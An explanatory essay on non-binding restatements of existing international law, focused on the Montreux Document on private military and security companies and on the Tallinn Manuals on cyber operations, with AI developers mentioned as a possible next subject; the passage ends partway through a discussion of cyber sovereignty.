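# Restating existing international law for new actors: private military companies, cyber operations and AI developers

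## What does it mean to restate international law, and why do it instead of writing a treaty?

International law is the body of rules that governs how states deal with one another and, in fields such as war and human rights, how they treat people. Much of it predates the things it now has to govern. When a new kind of actor appears, governments can negotiate a treaty about it. They can also take the more modest step of writing a restatement, a non-binding text that sets out what existing law requires in the new situation and claims to create no new duties.

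In 2008 seventeen governments restated existing international law for private military and security companies (PMSCs) in the Montreux Document. These companies sell services such as armed guarding, weapons operation, detention and training. Groups of legal specialists did the same for cyber warfare in the first Tallinn Manual in 2013, and the second manual added peacetime cyber operations in 2017. Lawyers and officials now face the same choice between restating the law and writing a treaty for AI developers, the companies that train and supply general-purpose AI models.

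### Where international law comes from

States make international law mainly in two ways. They join treaties, which bind only the states that consent to them. They also create customary international law, the unwritten law that arises when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. That belief, called *opinio juris*, distinguishes customary law from habit. Warships salute one another at sea, for example, but states don't consider the salute a legal duty.

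The usual list of sources of international law is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states. It requires the Court to apply treaties, custom and "general principles of law", and to use judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars only as "subsidiary means" for working out what the rules are (UC Law SF, *International Law Research Guide*). The article's wording addresses only the ICJ, but Lijnzaad (2022) observes in *Going for a test drive* that lawyers have come to treat it as the overview of sources for the whole system. She is a judge at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and a former legal adviser to the Dutch foreign ministry, and has taken part in several informal drafting projects.

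Soft law, meaning written standards that states or others adopt without making them legally binding, is not on the list. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that helps to codify international law, is now trying to distinguish treaties from the non-binding agreements that states make with one another. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, told the Commission that its drafting committee has provisionally settled on three features of these agreements: they are in writing, the participants are states or international organisations, and the text "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The committee chose the words "as such" because a non-binding text may still matter legally. Some members pointed out, for example, that it can serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined. The project does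 not cover agreements with private entities.

### What makes a text a restatement

Lawyers distinguish *lex lata*, the law as it now is, from *lex ferenda*, the law as someone would like it to be. A restatement is a claim about *lex lata*, so it can be right or wrong. If it is right, the duties it describes bind every state they apply to, including states that have never endorsed the text. Endorsements can't make a wrong restatement a correct account of the law on the day it appeared. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which launched the Montreux process with the Swiss government, explains in *The Montreux Document in a nutshell* that states declaring support for the document take on no new commitments, because the obligations were already theirs.

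Unlike a restatement, a treaty creates duties through the consent of states. Voluntary norms are advice on how states ought to behave, and their drafters do not claim that the law requires it. A code of conduct is usually for companies, which accept its terms by signing up. One example is the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which builds on the Montreux Document and, according to the ICRC, binds its member companies.

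The same idea can appear in more than one of these forms. In 2015 a UN group of government experts included in its voluntary norms for cyberspace that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for harmful cyber operations. Many governments hold that this is already binding law. The wording may hardly differ, but a state that ignores the norm owes its neighbours a remedy only if it is also a legal duty.

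Drafters sometimes go beyond *lex lata*. *Non-Binding Norms in the Law of Armed Conflict*, an essay from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, cites the ICRC's guidance on when civilians who join in fighting lose their protection, which it places closer to *lex ferenda*. Some of this is probably unavoidable, because a general rule from 1907 or 1949 does not specify how it applies to technology invented later, and whoever applies it has to choose between readings. Lijnzaad writes that the work takes "imagination and creativity" as well as interpretation.

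### Why companies are hard to reach

Almost all of these duties fall on states. No treaty on human rights or on international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, including the Geneva Conventions) mentions PMSCs by name. The ICRC's leaflet states without qualification that companies as such have no obligations under international law, but elsewhere it describes both PMSCs and their personnel as bound by humanitarian law, so even the promoters of the Montreux Document have not been wholly consistent. In practice the law applies to a company indirectly, in one of four ways.

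**Attribution** rules determine when a private person's or company's act counts as an act of a state. The International Law Commission (2001) set them out in its Articles on State Responsibility, a non-binding text that the UN General Assembly only took note of. Under Article 5 (quoted in full in Viñuales and Hailes, 2026, *Article 5*), a company's conduct is the state's own when that state's law empowers the company to exercise "elements of the governmental authority" and the company is acting in that capacity. The Commission's commentary, in an extract reproduced by IHRDA (the Institute for Human Rights and Development in Africa), gives the example of private security firms that work as prison guards and hold powers of detention and discipline. A state is also responsible for conduct that it instructs, directs or controls.

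These tests leave a good deal out. *Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands* describes states that use PMSCs to breach international law and then disclaim responsibility, and it notes that the ICJ has relied on the rules about state organs and state control rather than Article 5. It proposes a broader reading of Article 5, based on whether a function is inherent to the state, and presents that reading as existing custom. If courts agree, the gap narrows without new law; otherwise, the proposal is *lex ferenda*.

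**Due diligence** is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by others. A state breaches it by failing to take those steps, not merely because harm occurs. The state is then responsible for its own failure, and a company's act is not attributed to it. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that a privately owned smelter had sent across the border into the United States. The ICJ gave the duty its best-known form in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, holding that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Ridings's *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025) traces the idea from nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality to the ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) quotes the Court's finding in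 that opinion that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private companies' emissions.

The scope of the duty is unsettled. Ridings, who is leading the International Law Commission's new study of due diligence, finds it both as a free-standing obligation and as a standard of care attached to another obligation. If due diligence is only a standard of care, anyone who invokes it against a state must first find a separate rule that covers the kind of harm in question. Such a rule exists for cross-border pollution but may not exist for a new technology. Responding to Ridings's first report in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, fellow Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) adds that nobody has settled whether the duty stops at a state's territory, or how to apply the standard of what a state "ought to have known".

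A treaty can oblige states to regulate companies through national law, which then binds the companies directly. The OECD's 1997 convention against bribery of foreign officials, for example, requires member states to make such bribery a crime and provide for companies' liability. This approach depends on governments passing adequate laws, and the ICRC concedes that states often discover they lack the domestic legislation to deal with private military and security companies.

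**Criminal liability of individuals.** Everyone whose work is connected with an armed conflict, including company staff, must respect humanitarian law. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied poison gas to Nazi concentration camps, of a war crime. Two of his employees were tried with him, but the firm itself was not. Today the obstacles to prosecuting PMSC staff are mostly practical. The ICRC lists immunity agreements between governments, courts weakened by war, home states without jurisdiction over crimes abroad, and the difficulty of gathering evidence in a war zone.

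### The case for restating

The first reason the ICRC gives for why Montreux did not become a treaty is speed. Negotiations would have taken many years, and governments disagreed sharply over whether PMSCs should exist at all. A restatement let them set that disagreement aside, since a state can agree that the law of war applies to armed contractors and still want to ban them.

Amending the existing treaties is no quicker. The 1949 Geneva Conventions have no amendment procedure, but their 1977 Additional Protocols do. Lijnzaad explains that a state proposes a change, Switzerland consults all the parties and the ICRC on whether to call a conference, and each state must then accept the result individually, so different states may owe different duties for some time. Diplomats also fear ending up with weaker protections than they started with, because any government can propose weakening them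 once talks reopen. Lijnzaad reports that they call this the Pandora's Box dilemma.

A restatement needs no ratification. Some governments must also announce treaty talks to parliament or get its approval beforehand, which they don't have to do for an informal project. This is easier for ministries but leaves parliaments with less say.

The strongest reason to restate existing law may be that it rebuts the claim that new actors work in a legal vacuum. A guard who ill-treats a detainee commits a war crime whoever pays his wages, but before the Montreux Document, the lack of any treaty naming PMSCs made the claim sound plausible. Setting out such rules in a single text makes the claim harder to repeat. But a restatement cannot supply missing national legislation, which victims often need to sue and prosecutors often need to bring charges.

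### The case against

A restatement creates no court, inspectors or penalties. A government that ignores one acts unlawfully only if it also breaks the underlying rule, and the means of enforcing that rule stay the same. A clear text can help a great deal when states fall short because officials are unsure what the law requires, but it probably changes little when officials know and do not act.

Old rules may also fit new actors badly. Under the First Additional Protocol, a person is a mercenary only if he meets all six conditions in the definition. Among other things, he must have been recruited specifically to fight, must actually fight, must act chiefly for private gain and must not be a national of a party to the conflict. Most PMSC staff fail at least one of these tests, as the ICRC acknowledges, and drafters restating the law can only report that result. If they want a different outcome,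 they have to leave the gap for a treaty or stretch the definition, which is no longer restatement.

That treaty may then never come. Lijnzaad cannot think of a modern expert manual that states have turned into binding law, and she believes the manuals make a treaty seem less urgent. By her own account, however, experts began writing manuals because states were already unwilling to negotiate, and that unwillingness is a simpler explanation that also fits the record. But Michael Schmitt, who directed both Tallinn projects, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume* that a scholars' manual of 1880 heavily influenced the Hague rules on land warfare of 1899 and 1907. Courts later recognised those rules as custom. States were willing to hold conferences then, though, and they are now largely unwilling to do so for the law of war.

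### Who writes the text

Seventeen states negotiated the Montreux Document and finalised it by consensus. A government that endorses a text like this states in its own name what it thinks the law requires. The Tallinn Manuals are expert manuals, restatements that specialists write in their personal capacity and that states do not adopt, so they contain no such statement. Expert manuals fall outside the definition that the International Law Commission is drafting, and under Article 38 they count as scholarship, a subsidiary means of determining the law.

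Within that category, Schmitt thinks manuals deserve more weight than a single author's book because many experts, usually from several countries, have to agree on them after years of debate. He also acknowledges that some groups defer to one dominant member or fall into groupthink, and that a project on the law of military space operations split in two when some members, including him, decided that others were not objective enough. Lijnzaad objects that the groups appoint themselves, that the same few people, mostly Western men, keep appearing in them, and that they answer to nobody outside the academic world.

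Governments are more involved in these projects than the title pages suggest. They fund them, comment on drafts and let serving officials and officers attend as private individuals. Lijnzaad compares the arrangement to a test drive. A state can start to use the rules if it likes them, or object that professors do not make international law if it does not. National interest limits what officials will put on paper in state-negotiated texts, and Schmitt considers the freedom to look past it the experts' main advantage. Both he and Lijnzaad would still prefer states to take the lead on new legal questions. Lijnzaad attributes the turn to informal texts more to the absence of states than to the manuals.

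## What does the Montreux Document say, and how did states come to agree on it?

The Montreux Document has two parts. Part One contains 27 statements about what international law already requires of states, PMSCs and their staff during armed conflict. Part Two contains 73 good practices, recommendations that no state has a duty to follow. The ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009) reprints the text with explanatory comments, some of which go further than the text.

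### Iraq and the law on mercenaries

Rulers have hired private fighters since ancient times, but the modern industry developed after the Cold War, and some companies came to employ well over 10,000 people. Much of the industry's work has nothing to do with war. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the oversight of security forces, puts the number of private security officers active in South Africa in 2009 at 375,000.

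The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq brought large numbers of armed contractors into combat zones, and some officials doubted that the law of war covered them. James Cockayne, who later advised the Swiss government on the Document, recalls an example in the International Peace Institute's *Beyond Market Forces* (2009), the transcript of a panel in New York. Around 2002, while working for the Australian government, he joined a video call with American and British lawyers about a possible invasion of Iraq. Someone suggested that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to military contractors because contractors were not part of the regular armed forces.

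Contractors later took part in the abuse of prisoners. In September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company that protected US diplomats, opened fire at Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed 16 or 17 civilians, by Cockayne's count. The Swiss talks had already been running for more than a year, but the killings made the subject much harder for governments to ignore.

The existing rules on mercenaries seemed closest to the problem. In about twenty years, UN bodies had passed over a hundred resolutions condemning mercenaries, according to the United Nations' *Fact Sheet No. 28*. In 1989 the General Assembly adopted the *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries*, which makes it a crime for a mercenary to take a direct part in hostilities. The convention entered into force only in 2001, and the United Nations listed 37 parties in 2025.

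The 1989 UN Mercenary Convention largely follows the six conditions in the First Additional Protocol's definition of a mercenary, which exclude most company staff. It also covers people recruited for a planned act of violence to overthrow a government or break up a state.

Firms do not usually recruit convoy guards to fight, for example. An American guard in Iraq could not be a mercenary because he was a national of a party to the conflict, but a colleague from a neutral country might have been one if he met the other conditions. The ICRC adds that prosecutors would struggle to prove a guard's motive, or to show that he earned substantially more than a soldier, as the definition requires. Even where the definition fits, the convention only outlaws mercenaries and has no rules on how a state should vet, train or supervise contractors it may lawfully hire.

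### The negotiation

Switzerland and the ICRC launched their initiative in early 2006. The Document's preface lists five meetings of government experts, in January and November 2006, November 2007, and April and September 2008, though the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document* reports only four. The organisers also held four meetings with specialists from industry, universities and NGOs.

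The organisers chose which governments to invite. Peter Maurer, a Swiss ambassador on the International Peace Institute panel, explained that few countries hired private military companies and few hosted them, and he put the share of the three biggest clients at 85%. The group grew from 14 states to 17. Eight were European (Switzerland, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Austria, Sweden, Poland and Ukraine), three were Asian (Iraq, Afghanistan and China) and three were African (South Africa, Angola and Sierra Leone). The other three were the United States, Canada and Australia. The group included the main clients and countries where contractors had operated, but not Russia.

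Shaista Shameem, who chaired the UN working group on mercenaries, accepted Maurer's point about the clients but told the panel that the consequences reached much further. Members of her group had visited Afghanistan and found former warlords' men setting up small security firms. A larger group of states would have reflected those consequences better, but it would probably have taken longer, and the ICRC wanted a result in a reasonable time.

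Industry and civil society gave advice, but governments made the decisions. *Defining State Responsibility for Private Military Security Companies (PMSCs)* (Buzatu and Siebens, 2024) describes the outcome as the product of years of expert dialogue and consultation as well as negotiation. Cockayne was one of two NGO advisers to the Swiss from 2006, giving what *Regulating Private Military and Security Companies* (2008) calls "informal advice", so he is well informed about the process but not a detached observer of it. NGOs and companies cannot formally join the Document, because its main purpose is to recall the responsibilities of states.

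Maurer called the process difficult and mentioned "one or two withdrawals or skepticism" near the end, without naming the governments. Doug Brooks, president of the International Peace Operations Association, an industry trade body, told the same panel that companies had accepted the text months before it was finished. He said the hard part was getting states to agree on their own responsibilities. Brooks had an interest in presenting the industry as cooperative, but his account is plausible because nearly all the duties in the text fall on states.

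The 17 states adopted the Document by consensus on 17 September 2008, and 61 states now support it. Any participant could have blocked a sentence, so the wording had to be acceptable to the United States, China and Iraq alike. As a result, Part One is precise where it follows a treaty closely and much looser where governments disagree about the law.

### Part One: who owes what

The Document sorts states by their relationship to a private military company. A **Contracting State** hires the company directly. A **Territorial State** is one where the company operates. A **Home State** is the company's state of nationality, which is where it is registered or incorporated or, if its principal place of management is in another country, that country. One government can hold several of these roles. Maurer said the definitions were meant to end a "blame game" in which each government pointed to another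 or to the company.

The Montreux Document sets out four of the duties for all states in almost the same words. It adds other duties only for Contracting States, and one qualification for Territorial States.

| Duty | Contracting | Territorial | Home | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure respect for international humanitarian law, within their power | 3 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| Implement their human rights obligations | 4 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
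| Make grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions a crime, search for suspects, and try them or hand them over | 5 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| Investigate other international crimes, and prosecute or extradite where the law requires it | 6 | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| Keep their own obligations when they outsource, and keep certain tasks in state hands | 1, 2 | | | |
| Answer for company conduct that is attributable to them, and provide reparation | 7, 8 | | | |
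| Owe these duties only in areas they effectively control, if under occupation | | 13 | | |

*The numbers are those of the statements in Part One.*

**Contracting States** have the longest list of obligations. They keep all their existing obligations when they hire a company, and an occupying power must still maintain public order and safety when contractors do the work (statement 1). Statement 2 forbids them to outsource tasks that international humanitarian law explicitly assigns to a state agent, such as the role of the responsible officer in a prisoner-of-war camp. The ICRC explains that a contractor may still handle some of the camp's administration. This narrow prohibition does not mention combat, whereas the UN working group's draft treaty would have reserved combat, intelligence work and police powers to states.

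Under statement 3, a Contracting State must ensure that the companies it hires know the law and train their staff accordingly. It must also take appropriate measures to prevent violations and suppress those that occur, for instance through regulations or disciplinary action. The duty comes from Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect the conventions and to "ensure respect" for them.

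Statement 7 deals with attribution. A contract alone does not make the state responsible. Responsibility arises when international law attributes the conduct to the state, in particular if the company or its staff:

1. belong to the state's regular armed forces, because the state has incorporated them under its own legislation;
2. are members of organised armed forces, groups or units whose command is responsible to the state;
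3. hold power from the state to exercise elements of governmental authority, and act in that capacity; or
4. in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

The Document briefly explains the last two tests. Under the governmental authority test, a law or regulation must formally authorise the company to do what state organs normally do. On that wording, a contract alone may not be enough, although the ICRC's comments treat contracting out a prison as a likely case of attribution. Under the fourth test, the state must have specifically instructed the conduct or actually exercised "effective control" over it. A client that sets the route and pays the invoices would not normally meet that standard. The ICRC accepts that attribution is the exception. When attribution applies, the state owes reparation (statement 8).

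Territorial States have the power to regulate companies on their soil, but they may be losing a war there. Home States may have institutions that work well, but the company's conduct takes place abroad. The statements for all other states matter mostly when a suspect turns up in a country with no connection to the contract.

Only one sentence of the Montreux Document, statement 22, sets out companies' obligations. It requires them to comply with humanitarian and human rights law "imposed upon them by applicable national law", along with ordinary criminal, labour, tax and immigration law. If no national law imposes humanitarian or human rights law on companies, statement 22 does not do so either. This wording settles a point on which the ICRC's own descriptions are inconsistent. It is also narrower than Maurer's summary for the panel, which described the Document as a clear statement of companies'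 obligations.

**Staff**, unlike their employers, must obey humanitarian law directly, whatever their status, as well as the criminal law of the country where they work (statements 23 and 26). Their status is decided case by case, according to their functions. Most are civilians, who may be attacked only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In the ICRC's view, guarding a military base against enemy attack is direct participation, but guarding an embassy normally is not.

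Captured civilians who accompany the armed forces are entitled to prisoner-of-war status only in wars between states and only if they serve the forces themselves, so guards who work for a foreign ministry do not qualify. Staff who exercise governmental authority must comply with the state's human rights obligations.

Superiors can be criminally liable for failing to control their staff (statement 27). This applies to officers, officials, and company directors and managers who had effective authority and control over the people who committed the crime. A contract alone does not make someone liable. The ICRC explains that a military commander is liable if he knew or should have known of the crimes, whereas a civilian superior is liable only if he knew of them or consciously disregarded information about them.

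### Part Two: contracts and licences

Part Two translates the general duty to "ensure respect" into administrative steps that officials such as procurement officers can follow. It lists 23 good practices for Contracting States, 29 for Territorial States and 21 for Home States.

On training, for example, Statement 3 requires a Contracting State to make sure a company trains its staff. Good practice 10 suggests checking before the contract is signed whether the training covers the use of force, local culture and the handling of complaints from civilians. Good practice 14 suggests writing the requirement into the contract, with a right to terminate if the company fails to comply. Under good practice 21, officials on site oversee the work and can remove individual guards. If the company still falls short, good practice 20 suggests financial penalties and exclusion from future contracts.

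A contract can bind a company where international law does not, which partly makes up for the weakness of statement 22. But a contract works only if the client cares about its terms. Brooks complained that clients too often hired the cheapest firm without looking at its standards, and good practice 5 recommends that the lowest price not be the only criterion.

Territorial States can get a similar effect with licences. They can require a bond that the company forfeits for misconduct, cap the number of guards and weapons, and tell local people how to complain. A government at war may rely on the Contracting State's information about a company instead of investigating it alone. The Montreux Document advises Home States to consider licensing the export of security services and to have their embassies help monitor the companies.

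### A worked example: shooting from a convoy

Suppose state A is at war with state C and hires a firm registered and managed in state B to guard supply convoys on C's territory. The guards fire into traffic and kill civilians who posed no threat.

The guards have probably committed murder under C's law. If they fired deliberately and the shooting was connected to the war, they have also committed a war crime. The firm's liability depends entirely on national law. If neither B nor C makes companies liable for such acts, the firm has breached nothing in Part One, even if every guard is guilty. Its managers may be criminally liable under statement 27 if they had real control over the team and ignored reports of earlier shootings.

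Hiring the firm does not by itself make A responsible for the killings. If A's officers had ordered the guards to fire on any car that came close, the fourth test in statement 7 would probably be met, and A would owe reparation for the deaths. Without such orders, a claimant would have to argue that convoy protection is governmental authority and that A's law had formally conferred it, which is uncertain. Even if the killings are not attributable to A, it may still have breached its own duty under statement 3, for example if it never checked the guards' training or did nothing after earlier incidents.

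C must investigate the deaths and prosecute, as far as its courts still function. B must do what it can to make its companies respect the law, and must have criminal laws that cover such crimes. If a guard suspected of a grave breach flies to a fourth country, D, that country must look for him and either try him or hand him over.

The strictest of these duties concern grave breaches, which exist only in conflicts between states. If A were fighting rebels with C's consent, the duties in statements 5, 11, 16 and 20 to search for and try suspects would be replaced by the vaguer ones about other international crimes.

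At Nisour Square the United States was both the contracting state and the home state, and Iraq was the territorial state. Iraqi courts could not try the guards, because an order from the former occupation authority gave contractors immunity for acts under their contracts. It was also uncertain whether the American statute on contractors abroad covered guards who worked for the State Department. A US jury convicted four of them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020. The Document addresses such obstacles only in Part Two, where good practices 22 and 51 advise states to consider jurisdiction when they negotiate immunity agreements.

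### Does it really create no new duties?

The preface states that nothing in the Document should be read as limiting or enhancing existing obligations, or as creating new ones. This protects governments from the argument that they took on duties by endorsing the text, but it does not establish that each statement in the Document describes the law correctly.

Most of the Montreux Document's statements of existing law hold up well. Statements 5, 11, 16 and 20 paraphrase the Geneva Conventions, and the tests in statement 7 largely follow older law on armed forces and the International Law Commission's articles. The drafters might have liked to go further, but they did not ban the outsourcing of combat, and they put licensing and corporate criminal liability in Part Two, where states are only invited to act.

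Statement 7 is one of three more debatable places in the Montreux Document. It uses the "effective control" test, which the International Court of Justice has used since its Nicaragua judgment of 1986. In 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. The drafters chose the stricter of these two tests, which had better support at the time.

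Human rights law poses a different difficulty, because governments disagree about how far their obligations apply abroad. The drafters avoided the question. Under the document, Contracting States "are responsible to implement their obligations" and must prevent and remedy misconduct "in specific circumstances", which the text does not list. This wording creates no new duty, but it also does not tell an official whether human rights law covers a shooting abroad.

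The duty to ensure respect is the most doubtful of the three. Statement 18 applies it to every state, including those with no link to the company. In 2016 Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the US State Department, said the United States did not share the view that the Geneva Conventions require it to take steps to ensure respect by all states and armed groups at war. That is hard to reconcile with statement 18, which the United States had agreed to in 2008, unless the statement's phrase "within their power" is read very narrowly. This suggests that governments agreed on the wording of statement 18 without agreeing on what it requires.

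The claim is therefore mostly right, but the ICRC's comments are less careful than the text. According to the comments, Contracting States must "as a matter of law" use the contract to make sure companies know their obligations, whereas statement 3 leaves the means open.

### Criticisms and replies

Cockayne told the International Peace Institute panel that the Document was limited to armed conflict and that private clients, such as mining companies that hire guards in badly governed regions, still faced no effective controls. The preface partly addresses this by saying that the obligations and good practices may be "instructive" in comparable situations. The ICRC gives the example of guards on merchant ships threatened by pirates, and its *Speaking law to business* (2018) adds that duties outside humanitarian law apply to any use of PMSCs.

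That answer works for criminal jurisdiction and licensing, which do not depend on a war, but not for the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, which governs conduct only in armed conflict. A private client such as a mining company is never a Contracting State, so if it hires guards in a war zone, only the Territorial and Home States owe specific duties.

Another objection is that "within their power" is too vague to hold any state to. The ICRC answers that no state can prevent all harm by private companies, and that the law expects only due diligence. This is a fair account of the law, and a fixed standard would be unreasonable for a government that has lost control of half its territory. But the same phrase applies to rich states with working courts, and Part One sets no minimum for them. The good practices could serve as a standard, but the Document says explicitly that no state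 has to adopt any particular one.

Manjeev Singh Puri, an Indian ambassador in the audience at the New York panel, doubted that unclear law was the problem. He thought the states with the most sophisticated legal systems were finding the best excuses. Cockayne conceded that unwillingness was part of the problem. A clearer text does not change the incentives he described for American prosecutors, who he said had little reason to take on costly cases in dangerous places, with poor evidence and no local voters who cared about the result.

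Part One offers victims little. Statement 8 provides for reparation only where the company's conduct is attributable to the state, which the ICRC calls exceptional, and does not specify whether victims themselves can claim it. Statement 4 mentions effective remedies, but only "in specific circumstances". Civil liability and complaints procedures appear among the good practices. Victims have no international body to turn to, whereas the UN draft treaty would have created a complaints committee. Maurer did not really dispute the criticism, and called the Document a "humanitarian mitigation effort" that other measures would have to complement.

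The charge that the Document legitimises the industry troubled the organisers most. Maurer admitted that they had walked a fine line. The preface states that the text does not endorse the use of PMSCs, and an article on the adoption in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Swiss Initiative comes alive* reports no intention "to confer or deny legitimacy". The ICRC argues that humanitarian law governs every armed actor on the battlefield, whether or not its presence there is legitimate.

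This is legally sound, but the Document's political effect is harder to dismiss. Two industry associations supported the text almost immediately. The 100 points never mention mercenaries, a label the industry was keen to shed, and much of Part Two is a guide to hiring security companies well. Governments can still ban these companies, but the Document offers them little help in doing so.

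## How was the Tallinn Manual written, and does it only restate the law?

Governments negotiated the Montreux Document sentence by sentence and settled for loose wording where they disagreed about the law. Specialists wrote the Tallinn Manuals without needing any government's endorsement, so they could answer questions that states had avoided. This makes it harder to accept their claim that they set out only the law as it stood.

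### From Estonia to two manuals

In the spring of 2007, attackers flooded Estonian websites with so much traffic that government sites, banks and news outlets largely shut down for about three weeks. It was unclear whether a foreign state had directed the attackers. In *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, the American law professor Rebecca Ingber (2017) argues that Estonia had a reason to describe the attacks in the language of war, because it belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend one another.

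In 2008 NATO accredited a research and training institution in Tallinn, the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence. A group of countries sponsors the Centre, and NATO neither funds nor commands it. In 2009 the Centre invited independent experts to write a manual on the law of cyber warfare, and Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College directed the work. The experts concluded that the law of armed conflict had not applied to the attacks on Estonia, because the attacks did not amount to an armed conflict.

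The first manual, *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013), presents 95 rules, mostly about when states may use force and how they must fight. Almost all cyber incidents fall below the level of force or armed conflict, so the Centre started a second project the same year to cover peacetime law. Tallinn Manual 2.0 came out in February 2017 (Atlantic Council, *International Law and Cyber Operations*). It has 154 rules in four parts and twenty chapters (National Security Archive, 2019). The new chapters deal with sovereignty, due diligence, human rights, diplomacy, the sea, air, space and telecommunications. The rest of the book is the 2013 text, lightly revised.

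### Consensus rules and recorded disagreement

For the first manual, every member of the expert group researched and drafted rules. Three teams refined the drafts, and the whole group debated them at eight three-day meetings in Tallinn between 2010 and 2012. For the second manual, specialists in each field wrote first drafts, and a new group of 19 experts revised them in three one-week sessions in 2015 and 2016. Outside reviewers commented on both manuals.

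Every expert had to agree to each numbered rule. Observers from the ICRC, the US military's Cyber Command and a NATO command joined the debates on the first manual but had no vote. The experts agreed that each rule reflects customary international law unless it refers to a treaty. This is a bold position because custom requires general practice by states, and states keep most of their cyber operations secret. Schmitt, in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, concedes that this secrecy makes it difficult to identify any custom specific to cyberspace. The experts mostly asked how general rules that already bound states apply to computers, rather than trying to identify such custom.

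The rules are broad because unanimity is hard to reach. Writing in Just Security's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law of Cyber Operations* in the week of the launch, Schmitt called the rule that a state has authority over cyber infrastructure on its territory "hardly a normative epiphany". He considers the commentary after each rule the heart of the book. It gives the legal basis and examples, and it records disagreement in set phrases. Jensen, who sat in both groups, writes in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) that "some of the Experts" usually means several or a small minority, and "a few" means one or two. Where the experts "acknowledged a view", none of them held it.

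States had little involvement in the first manual. For the second, the Dutch foreign ministry invited them to comment on drafts at three two-day meetings in The Hague, known as the Hague Process. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations attended, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The experts did not have to accept the comments, but some changed their minds, and they rewrote part of a chapter after a State Department representative found a basic error.

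### When is a cyber operation a use of force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and customary international law both forbid states to threaten or use force against one another. The ICJ stated in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. The Charter does not define force, but older law settles a few points. States rejected a proposal to count economic pressure as force when they drafted the Charter in 1945. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ found that arming and training rebels against another government was a use of force, but that merely funding them was not.

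The experts filled this gap by comparing cyber operations with non-cyber ones. Under Rule 11 of the first manual, now Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be a use of force. The ICJ had used this phrase to separate an armed attack, which entitles the victim to fight back in self-defence, from lesser uses of force. The experts thought it equally useful for separating uses of force from lesser acts.

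The experts agreed that a cyber operation that kills or injures people, or damages or destroys objects, is a use of force unless the harm is trivial. For other cases, the commentary lists eight factors that states are likely to weigh.

| Factor | Question | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm did the operation do to people, property or critical national interests? | Physical harm points to force. Mere inconvenience never does. |
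| Immediacy | How soon did the effects appear? | Fast effects point to force, because they leave less time for a peaceful settlement. |
| Directness | How short is the chain from act to harm? | An explosion harms directly, whereas sanctions work through markets. |
| Invasiveness | How far did the operation intrude on protected systems? | Breaking into a secure military network counts for more than breaking into an open university server. |
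| Measurability | Can the victim quantify the effects? | A known share of disabled servers points to force more than a vague loss of confidence. |
| Military character | Was there a link to military operations? | A link makes force more likely. |
| State involvement | How close was a state to the operation? | Action by a state's own forces or agencies counts most. |
| Presumptive legality | Is this kind of act usually lawful? | Propaganda, spying and economic pressure point away from force. |

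Severity matters most, but states may also consider factors such as the political situation and the attacker's record. The commentary treats Stuxnet, the computer worm that hit Iranian nuclear facilities, as a clear use of force. The attacks on Estonia would probably fall short, because they disrupted services without causing physical damage. The experts could not agree on cases in between, such as a cyber operation that crashes a major stock exchange. Some would not call it an armed attack because the loss was only financial, while others thought the consequences were grave enough.

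The factors come from an article that Schmitt published in 1999. Papawadee Tanodomdej, a lecturer at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, objects that neither the article nor the manuals offer evidence from state practice. In *The Tallinn Manuals and the Making of the International Law on Cyber Operations* (2019), she argues that the list rests on Schmitt's intuition "disguised as an empirical method". She adds that invasiveness fits badly with attacks like those on Estonia, which overwhelm a system without entering it.

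The commentary already answers part of her first point, since it describes the factors as influences on states and "not formal legal criteria". They are a forecast of how governments will react, which could be wrong without making Rule 69 wrong. But a forecast needs evidence, and the experts supplied little. Her second point is weaker, because an operation that scores low on one factor can still be severe enough to qualify as a use of force.

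### Is sovereignty a rule of its own?

Lawyers usually take their definition of sovereignty from the 1928 Island of Palmas arbitration between the Netherlands and the United States. The award describes sovereignty as independence, meaning a state's exclusive right to exercise the functions of a state in its territory. A government may therefore regulate the servers and cables on its soil, but it is less clear how the definition applies to a foreign agency that reaches those servers remotely.

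The first group agreed that a cyber operation by one state violates another's sovereignty if it causes damage there, but could not agree about malware that only monitors activity. The second group went further in Rule 4, which forbids a state to violate another state's sovereignty through cyber operations. Jensen points out that this wording assumes that sovereignty is itself a rule, so violating it is unlawful even if the operation breaks no other rule.

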